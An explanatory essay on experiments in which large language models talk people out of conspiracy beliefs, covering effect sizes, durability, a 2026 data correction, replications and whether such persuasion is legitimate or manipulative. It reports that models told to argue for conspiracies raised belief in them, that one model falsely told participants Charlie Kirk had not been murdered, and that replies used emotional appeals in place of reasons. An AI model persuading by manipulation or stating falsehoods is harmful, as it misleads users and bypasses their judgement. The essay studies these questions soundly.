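# AI Dialogues That Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs: Are They Legitimate Persuasion?

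## What happened in the conversations and what has to be judged

In a debunking dialogue, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, argues against a conspiracy theory by answering the reasons a person gives for believing it. A conspiracy theory here explains an event as a secret, malevolent plot by powerful people. Some conspiracy theories are true. For example, the CIA ran MK-Ultra, a covert project that tested drugs and other interrogation methods on people who did not know they were subjects.

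Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported the best-known experiments with such dialogues in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024). They studied about two thousand Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory, and had roughly 60% of them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Belief in the theory under discussion fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still present two months later. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026 and kept the 20% figure.

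The fact that people changed their minds does not settle whether the researchers treated them well. Persuasion is legitimate here if the way it works does not wrong the person persuaded. Whether it turns out well is a separate matter, since a fair argument can end badly and a trick can leave someone better off.

### One person's path through the experiment

One participant believed that aliens had recently visited a shopping mall in Miami. The researchers put the conversations online, and Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints this participant's conversation in full.

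The researchers first asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then to give the evidence that had led them to it. This person wrote that every police officer in Miami had turned up at the mall, that the media had called it a fight among juveniles, and that a video showed something that looked like an alien. The person also asked why the whole force would come out for a fight without weapons.

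A separate run of GPT-4 Turbo then summarised the answer in one sentence. Its instructions were to pass no judgement, avoid the words "conspiracy theory", and use wording the writer would accept. The Miami participant's summary was that aliens had been at the mall and that the media had misreported the event as a juvenile fight despite the large police response and the video. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence at 78, on a scale of 0 (definitely false) to 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This number is the belief rating, and the theory a participant named and rated is the focal belief. The researchers excluded from their analysis anyone who gave a rating below 50 or said the sentence misstated their view.

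Three rounds of conversation followed. In its first reply, the model thanked the participant and agreed that the size of the police response was puzzling. It said that police often send many officers to a crowded place in case an incident is worse than reported. It added that a video can show a costume, a reflection or an edit, and that a real visit from space would have drawn worldwide attention. It conceded that none of this completely disproved the theory, and asked what the participant thought.

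The participant objected that a photo showed a figure surrounded by police, yet the police had arrested no one, and asked why the place was so lit up. In its second reply, the AI attributed the lights to safety and visibility, suggested that officers might have held someone briefly and let them go, and cited Occam's razor, the rule of thumb that the simplest explanation is often the right one. The participant then conceded that it had perhaps been an overblown fight. In its third reply, the AI mostly encouraged the participant to stay curious. The participant's second rating was 12.

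This case is not typical, since a fall of 66 points is far above the average. The conversation is also less factual than a reader might expect from the paper's title. The model's replies contain almost nothing specific about the incident in Miami, only general knowledge about police work and a list of possible events. *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes other conversations with more specific facts. One participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers, since it does not melt steel, and the model answered that the fuel burns hot enough to weaken steel. Another doubted that Lee Harvey Oswald could shoot well enough to kill President Kennedy, and learned that Oswald had been a sharpshooter in the Marines and fired from about 90 yards.

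### What the researchers told the model

Costello and colleagues told the model to "very effectively persuade" users to stop believing the theory in question. This was in the opening line of the instruction, which they published in full. They also gave the model the participant's belief rating and sent the participant's written explanation as the first message of the conversation. In the rest of the instruction, they asked for a response that would persuade the user "based on their own reasoning", a conversation that let people reflect on their beliefs and change them, and simple language.

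This instruction did not direct the model either to be accurate or to lie, and its wording was the same whatever theory the participant named. A few participants named true theories, such as MK-Ultra, and the model was instructed to argue against those too.

The conversations lasted only 8.4 minutes on average, but the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. Each reply appeared all at once after a loading screen. The model could not search the web. The researchers told participants that they were talking with an AI, even though earlier work suggested that people resist corrections from a machine.

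Participants were randomly assigned to this conversation or to a control condition, which received 40% of them. Those in the control condition also described a theory and rated it, but then talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The pets version was also a debate, in which the model was instructed to look for points of disagreement. People who rate the same statement twice within half an hour may change their rating slightly for reasons unrelated to argument, and the control condition measures that change.

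A second experiment repeated the procedure with small changes. The researchers asked about theories of secret plans, adding only that some people call these conspiracy theories. They also disabled pasting so that participants could not paste in text written by a chatbot.

### Why the result surprised people

Many psychologists expected facts to do little to change conspiracy beliefs. On the older view, as its critics Costello and colleagues summarise it, people take up conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs for control over their surroundings, certainty, security and a sense of being unique. Believers therefore have a motive to protect these theories, and loyalty to a group adds another. They may then engage in motivated reasoning, weighing evidence by whether it suits them, and so dismiss counterevidence. Costello told the Los Angeles Times that a secret society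 in charge of everything is, in some sense, a more comfortable idea than chaos.

Past attempts at correction seemed to support this. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found a small average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 273 comparisons. The interventions it covered had related but somewhat different goals.

The three researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address the specific evidence believers relied on. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who has never heard of the photo or bullet they cite. Two people may also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a leaflet against the theory in general will miss both people's reasons. A language model is trained on a wide range of text and can answer each person's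 particular points, so the researchers could use one to test whether corrections had failed because believers were closed to evidence or because nobody had brought them the right evidence. In MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), Costello favours the second explanation, saying that much of the time people "just didn't have the right information".

The experiment does not rule out the older view, and the researchers grant that needs and motives may still play some part. Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent who studies why people embrace such beliefs, pointed out to the Los Angeles Times that most participants kept their belief despite good rebuttals from a respectful chatbot. He thought this showed more resistance than open-mindedness. The dispute also matters for the ethics. A debunking dialogue looks like ordinary correction if people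 hold these beliefs because they lack information, but if the beliefs meet a need, it is less clear what an eight-minute conversation changed, or how.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025), the philosopher Robin McKenna uses a standard, broad definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has some measure of freedom. For example, if a woman uses any honest or charming means to talk her brother into no longer buying a useless food supplement, she has persuaded him.

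Rational persuasion is narrower, and means changing someone's mind by giving relevant reasons and evidence that the person can assess. McKenna quotes a version by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas with four conditions: the persuader brings about the change, does so only by offering reasons, the other person changes because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. The sister meets these conditions if she shows her brother a trial in which the supplement did nothing and he stops because of the trial. If he stops because he is tired of the subject, the third condition fails, however well she argued.

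Coercion changes a person's options. The sister coerces her brother if she threatens to stop paying his rent. He can see exactly what she is doing, and he may give up the supplement while still believing in it.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses, exploits or disregards a person's capacity to assess reasons. Theories differ on which of these is essential, and some also require that the influence be hidden. The sister manipulates her brother if she invents a friend who fell ill from the pills, or plays on his guilt about their late mother.

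Epistemic paternalism is interfering with what a person hears or believes, without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. The sister practises it if she secretly blocks the seller's newsletter from her brother's inbox. She may also come close to it when she brings him the trial results uninvited, so a single act can be both rational persuasion and paternalism.

These definitions are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a person. Mitchell and Douglas require an intention, and people disagree about whether a language model has any. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid this problem by classifying a model's outputs. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to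 convince by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. In the conspiracy experiments, there was an intention regardless, because the researchers wrote the model's instruction.

The word "only" in the second condition is harder to apply. The Miami replies mixed reasons with thanks and compliments, so a strict reading would disqualify them, along with most human conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to hold in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Judging the debunking dialogues requires knowing how much the compliments contributed to the persuasion.

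### Two verdicts

The favourable verdict is that the dialogues were good argument. The researchers asked people what they believed and why, and the model answered those reasons instead of reciting a stock rebuttal. Participants could object, and when the Miami participant did, the model's next reply addressed the objection. They knew they were talking to a machine, and they were free to keep their rating unchanged. The approach also treats believers as people who can weigh evidence, which the older view does not. El-Sayed and colleagues report that the standard position in bioethics is that rational persuasion is always permissible because it appeals to a person's capacity for reason. If the dialogues were rational persuasion, that position gives little ground for objecting to them.

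The unfavourable verdict starts from the instructions the researchers gave the model. They fixed the conclusion before the conversation began, and a participant with a better argument could not have changed it. They told the model to be effective but did not tell it to be fair. On this view, the dialogue was a method for changing minds that happened to be used for a good cause, and the cause does not make the method legitimate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models instructed to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief in them. The fact that the model presented facts does little to answer the objection. McKenna describes a historian who seems to set out the plain record but picks only what flatters a favourite figure. McKenna allows that the historian may even count as engaging in rational persuasion,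 but holds that the historian is still being manipulative. McKenna also rejects the step from "this method tends to change minds rationally" to "this method is permissible".

Both verdicts depend on facts about the dialogues and on moral claims, and experiments can check only the facts. Five tests separate the issues.

1. Did evidence change people's minds? This settles whether the dialogues were rational persuasion at all, or whether belief fell because of the model's politeness, fluency or air of authority.
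2. Would the same method work for falsehoods? This settles whether the method itself favours the truth, or whether everything depends on who writes the instruction.
3. Did people know what was going on, and did they agree to it? This settles whether the influence was hidden from them and whether they had a real chance to refuse it.
4. How were the arguments chosen? This settles whether the model answered a person's stated reasons or played on their traits and weaknesses, and whether it matters that the aim was to win.
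5. Is it disrespectful to correct someone for their own good? This settles whether a dialogue that passes the other four tests can still wrong the person, simply because nobody asked for the correction.

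## How far belief fell, how long it lasted, and what was corrected in 2026

All five tests concern a change in belief, and how much they matter depends partly on how big the change was and whether it lasted. Costello and colleagues measured the change in two experiments, Study 1 in January 2024 and Study 2 in February and March. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below are from 2024, before the correction.

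### The size of the fall

In Study 1, belief ratings fell 16.8 points more among people who had a debunking dialogue than among people in the control condition. In Study 2, the gap was 12.3 points. Ratings in the control condition dropped by only about 1% in Study 1 and 3% in Study 2, so rating the same statement twice explains very little of the fall.

The effect sizes (d) were 1.15 and 0.79, though the differences in points are easier to interpret. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the scores, which lets readers compare studies that use different scales. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. These two values may overstate the effect a little, because the researchers kept only people whose belief started at 50 or higher. Their scores are probably closer together than the general public's, and a smaller spread gives a larger d.

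The "about 20%" in the headlines is a percentage of the starting rating. A person who starts at 80 and falls by 20% loses 16 points and ends at 64. On the scale, 75 was labeled "probably true", so this person has moved from slightly above that label to about halfway between it and "uncertain". The same percentage drop takes someone from 100 to 80, or from 60 to 48.

Most participants therefore became less sure of the theory but did not come to disbelieve it. In Study 1, 27.4% of the people in the debunking condition ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% in the control condition. The dialogue moved about a quarter of people below the midpoint who would otherwise have stayed at or above it.

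In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Justin Dollman (2025) objects to giving the midpoint so much weight. He argues that a fall from 80 to 40 and a fall from 40 to 20 both halve a person's belief, and that nothing special happens at 50. He has a point, because this measure counts a fall from 51 to 49 as a success but a much larger fall, from 95 to 55, as a failure. Still, the midpoint shows how many people stopped thinking that the theory was more likely true than false, which many readers will want to know.

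An average also hides people whose belief rose, and Dollman's data give a rough idea of how many there may be. Costello and colleagues had set up a public website where anyone could argue with the chatbot, and Costello gave Dollman the results. Most of the site's more than 30,000 visitors did not finish, and about a third of those who did withheld their answers. Among those who finished and shared their answers, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change, and 17% ended more certain. The most common pair of ratings, at 9%, was 100 before and 100 after.

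Dollman calls this a replication, but it does not check the 2024 data, and it cannot show what caused the changes because the website had no control condition. Visitors chose to come, 68% of those who gave their politics leaned Democratic, and Dollman suspects that some were trolling. He also kept people who started below 50, including a group who rated their own theory at 0 and so could not go lower. His figures are most useful as a warning that belief can fall on average while a sizeable minority become more convinced.

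Participants rated a sentence that GPT-4 Turbo had written for them, so some may have lowered their ratings because they came to doubt its wording rather than the theory. Costello and colleagues checked this in Study 1, where participants also completed the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory, a standard questionnaire about 15 well-known theories, before and after the conversation. For 303 people, the focal belief closely resembled one of the 15, and their ratings of that theory as the questionnaire worded it fell by 12 points more than in the control condition. This is smaller than the main result of 16.8 points, but it suggests that most of the effect was not due to wording.

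### Where the effect was smaller

The table gives the extra fall in focal belief, compared with the control condition, for several groups in the 2024 paper. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

| Group | Extra fall (points) | Effect size (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, everyone | 16.8 | 1.15 | 13.8 to 19.7 |
| Study 2, everyone | 12.3 | 0.79 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
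| A separate sample of less attentive survey-takers | 11.0 | 0.53 | 5.9 to 16.1 |
| Theories about COVID-19 | 11.8 | 0.73 | 7.0 to 16.6 |
| Theories about fraud in the 2020 election | 10.6 | 0.82 | 5.5 to 15.7 |
| People who endorsed nearly all 15 questionnaire theories | 9.1 | 0.53 | 2.7 to 15.4 |
| People who rated their theory as most important to them | 5.8 | 0.53 | 0.3 to 11.4 |

The subject of the theory made little difference. The researchers sorted the focal beliefs into 12 common types, and the dialogues reduced belief in all but one.

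The theory's importance to the person made more difference. In Study 2, participants rated how important the theory was to their beliefs or their understanding of the world from 0 to 8. The more important it was, the less their belief fell. At the top of the scale the extra fall was 5.8 points, with an interval wide enough to include both almost no effect and one close to the average. Costello and colleagues stress that the dialogues worked even here, though the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). A second analysis, which they devised after collecting the data, estimated the effect separately for people with different combinations of traits. It put the fall among those who called their theory "extremely important" between 4.5 and 17.7 points, with a median of 9.7. The effect on committed believers is therefore probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

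Even these people had signed up to take surveys for money. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test more deeply committed people, such as those who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy organisations.

### Two months later

Costello and colleagues asked the Study 1 participants to rate the same sentence again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, the average rating had moved by less than one point since the end of the conversation. At two months, the confidence interval for the change extended about 2 points in either direction, so the data are consistent with a slight relapse but not a large one.

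The first follow-up reached 631 people and the second 529, losses of about 16% and 32% of participants. These losses could make the effect look more durable than it was if people who had gone back to their theory were less willing to answer another survey about it.

To check whether dropout had biased the result, the researchers made two comparisons. People dropped out at almost the same rate in both conditions, and the dropouts from the debunking condition had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. Both findings are reassuring, but they don't show what the missing people believed two months later. When the researchers made the stricter assumption that everyone who failed to return had gone fully back to their original rating, the effect was 12.7 points.

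The paper describes this last check as covering the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up. That figure fits the 10-day survey better than the two-month one, which about a third of participants missed. A rough calculation for the two-month survey makes the most pessimistic assumption about the dropouts, that the missing 32% of the debunking group had lost the whole effect. If the rest had kept 16.8 points, the average would be 11.4 points, about two-thirds of the original effect.

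### Effects beyond the theory discussed

The researchers also used the questionnaire to check for changes in beliefs that had not been discussed. They removed any item that matched the participant's focal belief and compared ratings of the others. On average, these ratings fell by 3.1 points in the debunking condition and rose by 1.6 in the control condition. Two months later, ratings in the debunking condition were still 2.5 points below their starting level.

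The numbers are small partly because most people disbelieved most of the theories to begin with. For theories a participant had initially rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points, against 3.3 in the control condition. The drop in the control condition can be explained statistically, since some of those high ratings were high by chance and such ratings tend to come out lower the second time. The remaining difference of about 6 points still looks like an effect of the dialogue, and at two months it was 5.3 points.

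This spillover is harder to interpret than the main result. Someone who has discussed Oswald's marksmanship for eight minutes has heard nothing about the moon landing. Participants may have learnt a general lesson that they could reasonably apply to other theories, for example that strange details often have boring explanations, or that a source they trusted had been wrong. But they may also have picked up a vaguer sense that conspiracy theories are not respectable, or that the people running the survey disapproved of them. Either the lesson or the vaguer sense would produce the same fall in the ratings.

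In Study 2, the researchers asked what participants intended to do. After a debunking dialogue, participants were moderately more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory (standardised effect 0.39) and to ignore or argue against people who believed it (0.42). The dialogue had no clear effect on willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, but few participants had wanted to join one beforehand.

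These are statements of intention made minutes after the conversation. The researchers tried to measure something closer to actual behaviour by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory, which the participant could sign. But one person who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens. The researchers later had crowd workers judge 404 of the petitions. A majority of raters thought the petition opposed the theory in only about half the cases, so the researchers dropped the measure.

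It is also unclear whether all of the intended behaviour is an improvement, because the question about other believers combined ignoring them with arguing with them. Becoming more willing to challenge a friend's theory arguably makes someone a better participant in debate, but it is less clear that becoming more willing to ignore the friend is an improvement.

### The correction

In February 2026, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. In June, the journal issued an expression of concern about the paper. Such a notice warns readers of a possible problem while the editors look into it. The researchers had reported the problem to the journal themselves in May, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

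According to Phelan's summary of the notice in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper's rules for screening participants did not match those in the published analysis code. The public dataset also contained extra rows, added by an error in merging files. Because of these two faults, people had trouble reproducing the paper's exact numbers.

The version of the paper that Costello and colleagues posted online gives inconsistent participant counts. Its abstract gives 2,190 conspiracy believers, but its description of the methods gives 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327. The journal's notice did not list the affected figures, so it is unclear whether this mismatch was among the inconsistencies that led to the notice.

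The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data. They said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the conclusions would change. This was the researchers' own assessment, and the journal was still evaluating the new analysis at that stage. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. He also thought that journals should rerun a paper's full analysis from its data and code before accepting it.

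The corrected data appeared on 29 September 2026. After proper screening, Study 1 had 748 participants and Study 2 had 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had given a rating both before and after the conversation. Costello and colleagues also clarified parts of the analysis. For instance, they had reported in the 2024 paper that the main results used robust standard errors, a way of calculating uncertainty that makes fewer assumptions about the data. The corrected analysis follows the original code, which used ordinary standard errors. This choice affects the confidence intervals but not the estimates.

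The researchers' description of the corrected data keeps the paper's main claims but gives no new effect sizes or figures in points, so the figures above are from 2024.

The central finding is unlikely to be an artefact of the extra participants removed in the correction. The main sample shrank by 146 people, or about 7%. Even if all 146 had been in the debunking condition, and each person's belief had fallen by 50 points more than everyone else's, removing them would lower the average fall by between five and six points. The effect would be noticeably smaller, but it would not disappear. This is only a rough estimate, because the correction may also have changed some of the records that remained.

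### Whether the needs behind the belief remain

Robbie Sutton, the psychologist who saw mostly resistance in these results, has co-written reviews that support the older view that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs. On that view, one could object that the dialogues' few minutes of facts about building fires or police procedure do nothing for a person who needs to feel that someone is in control. If the need remains, the belief would gradually return after the conversation, or the person would adopt another theory that meets the same need.

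Costello and colleagues respond that the belief did not rise again within two months. Belief in other theories also fell, so people do not seem to have replaced one theory with another. The researchers add that the model mostly offered evidence and ordinary explanations, and did not try to satisfy anyone's needs.

Costello and colleagues also appeal to a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. According to the theory, a change of mind tends to last if people thought carefully about the arguments (the central route) and to fade if they responded to superficial cues or emotional appeals (the peripheral route). Because the fall in belief lasted, Costello and colleagues infer that participants had seriously considered the arguments.

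This is a good answer to the prediction that people would relapse, but a weaker one to the view behind it. The researchers did not measure anyone's need for control or certainty, so they cannot say whether those needs changed or how much they had contributed to the belief. Belief fell least among people for whom the theory was most important, and most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Both results fit the older view. A person whose belief fell from 80 to 64 could still rely on the theory to meet those needs. Evidence may account for part of a typical conspiracy belief and needs for another part, and the dialogues may have worked on the first.

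### What a lasting change shows about legitimacy

In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Bonnefon and Bago welcomed the result as evidence that generative AI can do good as well as spread misinformation. They emphasized that the effect persisted, which matters to anyone who wants fewer people to believe false things. Persistence may also seem to show that the method was fair, on the assumption that people do not hold on for months to something they were tricked into.

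The persistence of a belief does not show that the person came to it by reasoning. Indoctrination is worrying largely because it lasts. A child who learns a doctrine by repetition, in a school that punishes questions, may hold it for life without ever having assessed a reason for it.

Persistence could still count as evidence of reasoning if changes produced by unfair means usually faded faster. The theory of two routes suggests that they might, but nobody has made the most useful comparison here, which is between beliefs that a model lowered with good arguments and beliefs that a model raised with bad ones. *Science*'s 2024 paper covers only the first kind. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment on the second, in which a model argued for theories that participants had been unsure about. Straight after the final ratings,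 the researchers told these participants that the model had deceived them, and gave them a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims. This was responsible, but it means that the experiment cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without the correction.

The follow-ups make it less likely that participants lowered their ratings only because they felt under pressure or wanted the conversation to end. If they had, many would probably have raised their ratings again later. They had two months in which to look up the model's claims, talk to people who shared the theory, or come across it again online, and on average their ratings stayed down. This is some evidence that they were comfortable with the change. It would be better evidence if the researchers had reported whether people had checked anything or thought about the conversation again.

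Persistence also makes it more important that the conversations pass the other tests. If a persuader uses a wrongful method whose effect wears off overnight, the person's judgement is impaired for an evening. An eight-minute conversation that alters what people believe two months later is a more serious intervention in their lives, because if it worked by something other than reasons, it has affected their beliefs for that whole time.

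## Whether the effect repeats with other beliefs, events and samples

Most of the theories in the 2024 experiments had circulated for years, so the model could draw on existing rebuttals. The dialogues might do worse against beliefs tied to prejudice or party loyalty, or against theories so new that nobody has collected the evidence yet. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the dialogues on theories about Jews. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested them on the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested them on theories about two shootings, each only days old.

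The table gives the extra fall in belief straight after a debunking dialogue, compared with the control condition.

| Belief | Study | Model | Participants | Extra fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories about Jews | Rabb and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | 13.1 |
| Theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump | Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 472 | 7.0 |
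| Theories about the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk | Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,042 | 7.5 |
| Fraud decided the 2020 election (second experiment) | Hopkins and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 598 | 2.8 |

Belief fell in every case, with models from three companies, and all four results are statistically significant. But the largest fall is almost five times the smallest, and only the antisemitism result is as large as the 2024 results.

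### Theories about Jews

In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues surveyed 2,432 American adults online, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Just over half rated at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories above 50 on the belief scale. The most popular theory was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. More than one in ten leaned towards believing that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated.

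In their own words, these 1,224 people explained the theory they had rated highest and gave their evidence for it. Their reasons varied widely. One theory holds that Jewish groups are changing the makeup of the American population to win elections, and 60% of the distinct claims people made for it came from one person each.

The experiment's two comparison groups both talked with Claude, Anthropic's model, about working from home. One group then read a warning that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. Belief fell 13.1 points more after a debunking dialogue than after the chat alone, and 9.3 points more than after the chat with the warning. The warning therefore lowered belief by about 4 points.

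Rabb and colleagues conclude that the theories' long history and ties to prejudice do not make them resistant to facts. That conclusion is fair for the average participant, but the dialogue was somewhat less effective among the quarter who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall, and among those who viewed Jews least favourably.

Participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. The dialogues did not change this rating on average, but among the 266 people who started below 50, it rose 7.3 points more than in the control group (95% interval 3.5 to 11.2). The researchers take this as a sign that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice, since the dialogues were about the theory and did not appeal for sympathy. The idea is plausible, but 266 people split across three groups is a small sample, and a month later the researchers found no significant difference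 between the groups on this rating.

The effect on belief lasted better. Of the 1,224 participants, 896 answered a second survey about five weeks later. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 after it, then rose to 70.3 by the second survey, so about four-fifths of the drop remained. Belief in the control group drifted down over the same weeks, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The difference was still statistically significant, but the effect faded more than in 2024, when average belief changed by less than one point in two months.

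The researchers' headline figure is that 49% of the effect persisted. They calculated it by using each person's immediate change, whatever caused it, to predict that person's change a month later, so it does not mean that the gap between the groups had halved.

### The 2020 election

Hopkins and colleagues ran two experiments before the 2024 presidential election, with 1,170 and 598 participants. Their average age was 56, and 87% had voted for Trump in 2020. Participants rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 result and, much as in the earlier experiments, how confident they were in a summary of their own claim about the election.

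In the larger experiment, the model argued against every participant, so there was no neutral control group. With some participants, the model answered the reasons they gave. With others, it appealed to values they had described earlier. It told a third group they were wrong, and was instructed not to use evidence or reasoning. Answering people's reasons lowered their belief in decisive fraud by 2.5 points more than plain contradiction did, and their confidence in their own claim by 2.4 points more.

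In the smaller experiment, dialogues that answered people's reasons lowered belief in fraud by 2.8 points and confidence in their own claim by 3.1, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. In another set of calculations, the researchers found that confidence in the personal claim fell by just over 4 points in both experiments. That is still well below the 10.6 points that the 2024 paper found among people who had named election fraud as their theory.

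Dropout may also have inflated these results. In the larger experiment, 15% of people quit when the model answered their reasons, compared with 7% when it only contradicted them. If the least persuadable people were the most likely to quit, the true effect is even smaller.

The election results may be so weak because Hopkins and colleagues raised fraud with everyone, while the 2024 participants who discussed it had named it themselves. Another possible explanation is that the model was contradicting mostly Trump voters about Trump's defeat while he was running again, and agreeing with it may have felt like changing sides. The experiments cannot separate these explanations. Under either one, the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for a live party dispute.

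### Events only days old

On 13 July 2024, a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. He left no manifesto, and very little was known about his motives. Within a week, 11% of Americans in a national survey believed that someone had staged the attack, and 12% that Democratic operatives had planned it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues began their first experiment three days after the shooting and their second in September 2025, six days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah.

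Both events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the researchers included a digest of news reports in the instruction, covering confirmed facts, rumours investigators had debunked, and open questions. In the Kirk experiment, the model could also search the web to verify facts, but it still wrongly told 34 people that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of them were among the believers the researchers analysed, and leaving those conversations out did not materially change the immediate results.

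A third group in each experiment read a fact sheet with 15 points about the event and citations to news organisations. The dialogue lowered belief in people's own theories by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet after the Trump shooting, and by 6.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* repeats a comparison by Cornell University, where two of the researchers work, that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The difference in points is a safer guide than this ratio, which is high because the fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point. A slightly better fact sheet would have cut the ratio sharply. On a separate question about whether there had been a cover-up, the dialogue's advantage over the Trump fact sheet was 3.2 points, which just missed statistical significance.

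The researchers had GPT-4o sort each of the model's sentences by the strategy it used, and had people code 300 of the sentences as a check. They did the same for an earlier set of conversations about older theories. After the Trump shooting, the share of sentences using facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the earlier set. The model spent more of its sentences urging caution while little was known (7.2 points more), recommending credible sources (6.2 points) and asking questions that prompted reflection (5.2 points). The mix of strategies for Kirk was closer to that of the earlier set, because more facts were available, but the model spent more of its sentences on the harm that conspiracy theories do (7.4 points). One published example was "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families."

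Urging caution can be a good argument. Someone who is 80% sure of a secret plot a week after a shooting, when almost nothing is known about the gunman, should probably be less sure. But the same argument would apply if the plot were real, and it also counts against anyone who is certain that there was no plot. The sentence about victims' families is weaker reasoning, because it gives people a motive to drop the theory but no reason to think it false. The researchers counted the strategies but did not vary them, so how much either kind of sentence contributed is unknown.

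The follow-up surveys asked about new events instead of repeating the original question. Two months after the Trump shooting, police caught a second gunman on one of Trump's properties, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about it. Those who had taken part in a debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

Halving the odds of holding a belief reduces its likelihood by less than half. If 50% of the comparison group held the belief, halving the odds would bring that down to 33%, not 25%. The abstract of an earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which covered only the Trump experiment, described the result as "half as likely". The 2026 version is more careful, and calls the evidence for carry-over suggestive.

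That caution comes largely from the Kirk follow-up. About two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, there was a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and 872 of the believers later answered questions about it. The debunking dialogue had no detectable effect on their suspicions about the shooting (a fall of 0.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 2.4). Belief in general conspiracy theories, such as secret groups controlling world politics, was 3.3 points lower among those who had the debunking dialogue than in the comparison groups. When the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

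Neither follow-up shows whether people still doubted their original theory about Trump or Kirk. So for events only days old, there is good evidence that the dialogues reduce belief immediately, but no direct evidence that the reduction lasts.

### Who has repeated the result

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the 2024 experiments, are also among the researchers on all three of these projects. In *Human-AI dialogue research*, they list 13 papers from their team, on subjects that include climate change, charitable giving and vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. One of these papers reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 people. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the experiment found that belief falls whether or not people think they are talking to a human. The three also worked on *Large language models can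 effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, in which GPT-4o lowered belief when instructed to debunk.

The team has repeated its result so often, with new models and new subjects, that chance is an unlikely explanation. Repetition by the same team is less effective at exposing a flaw in the method its experiments share. Most of these experiments reuse the 2024 procedure, and if that procedure makes people report more change than they feel, all the experiments that use it will overstate the effect.

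Other teams are better placed to find such a flaw. Brendan Nyhan's report of two successful repeats at Dartmouth is encouraging, but without details of the samples, effect sizes and any follow-up, readers can't tell whether the effect was as large or lasted as long as in the original study.

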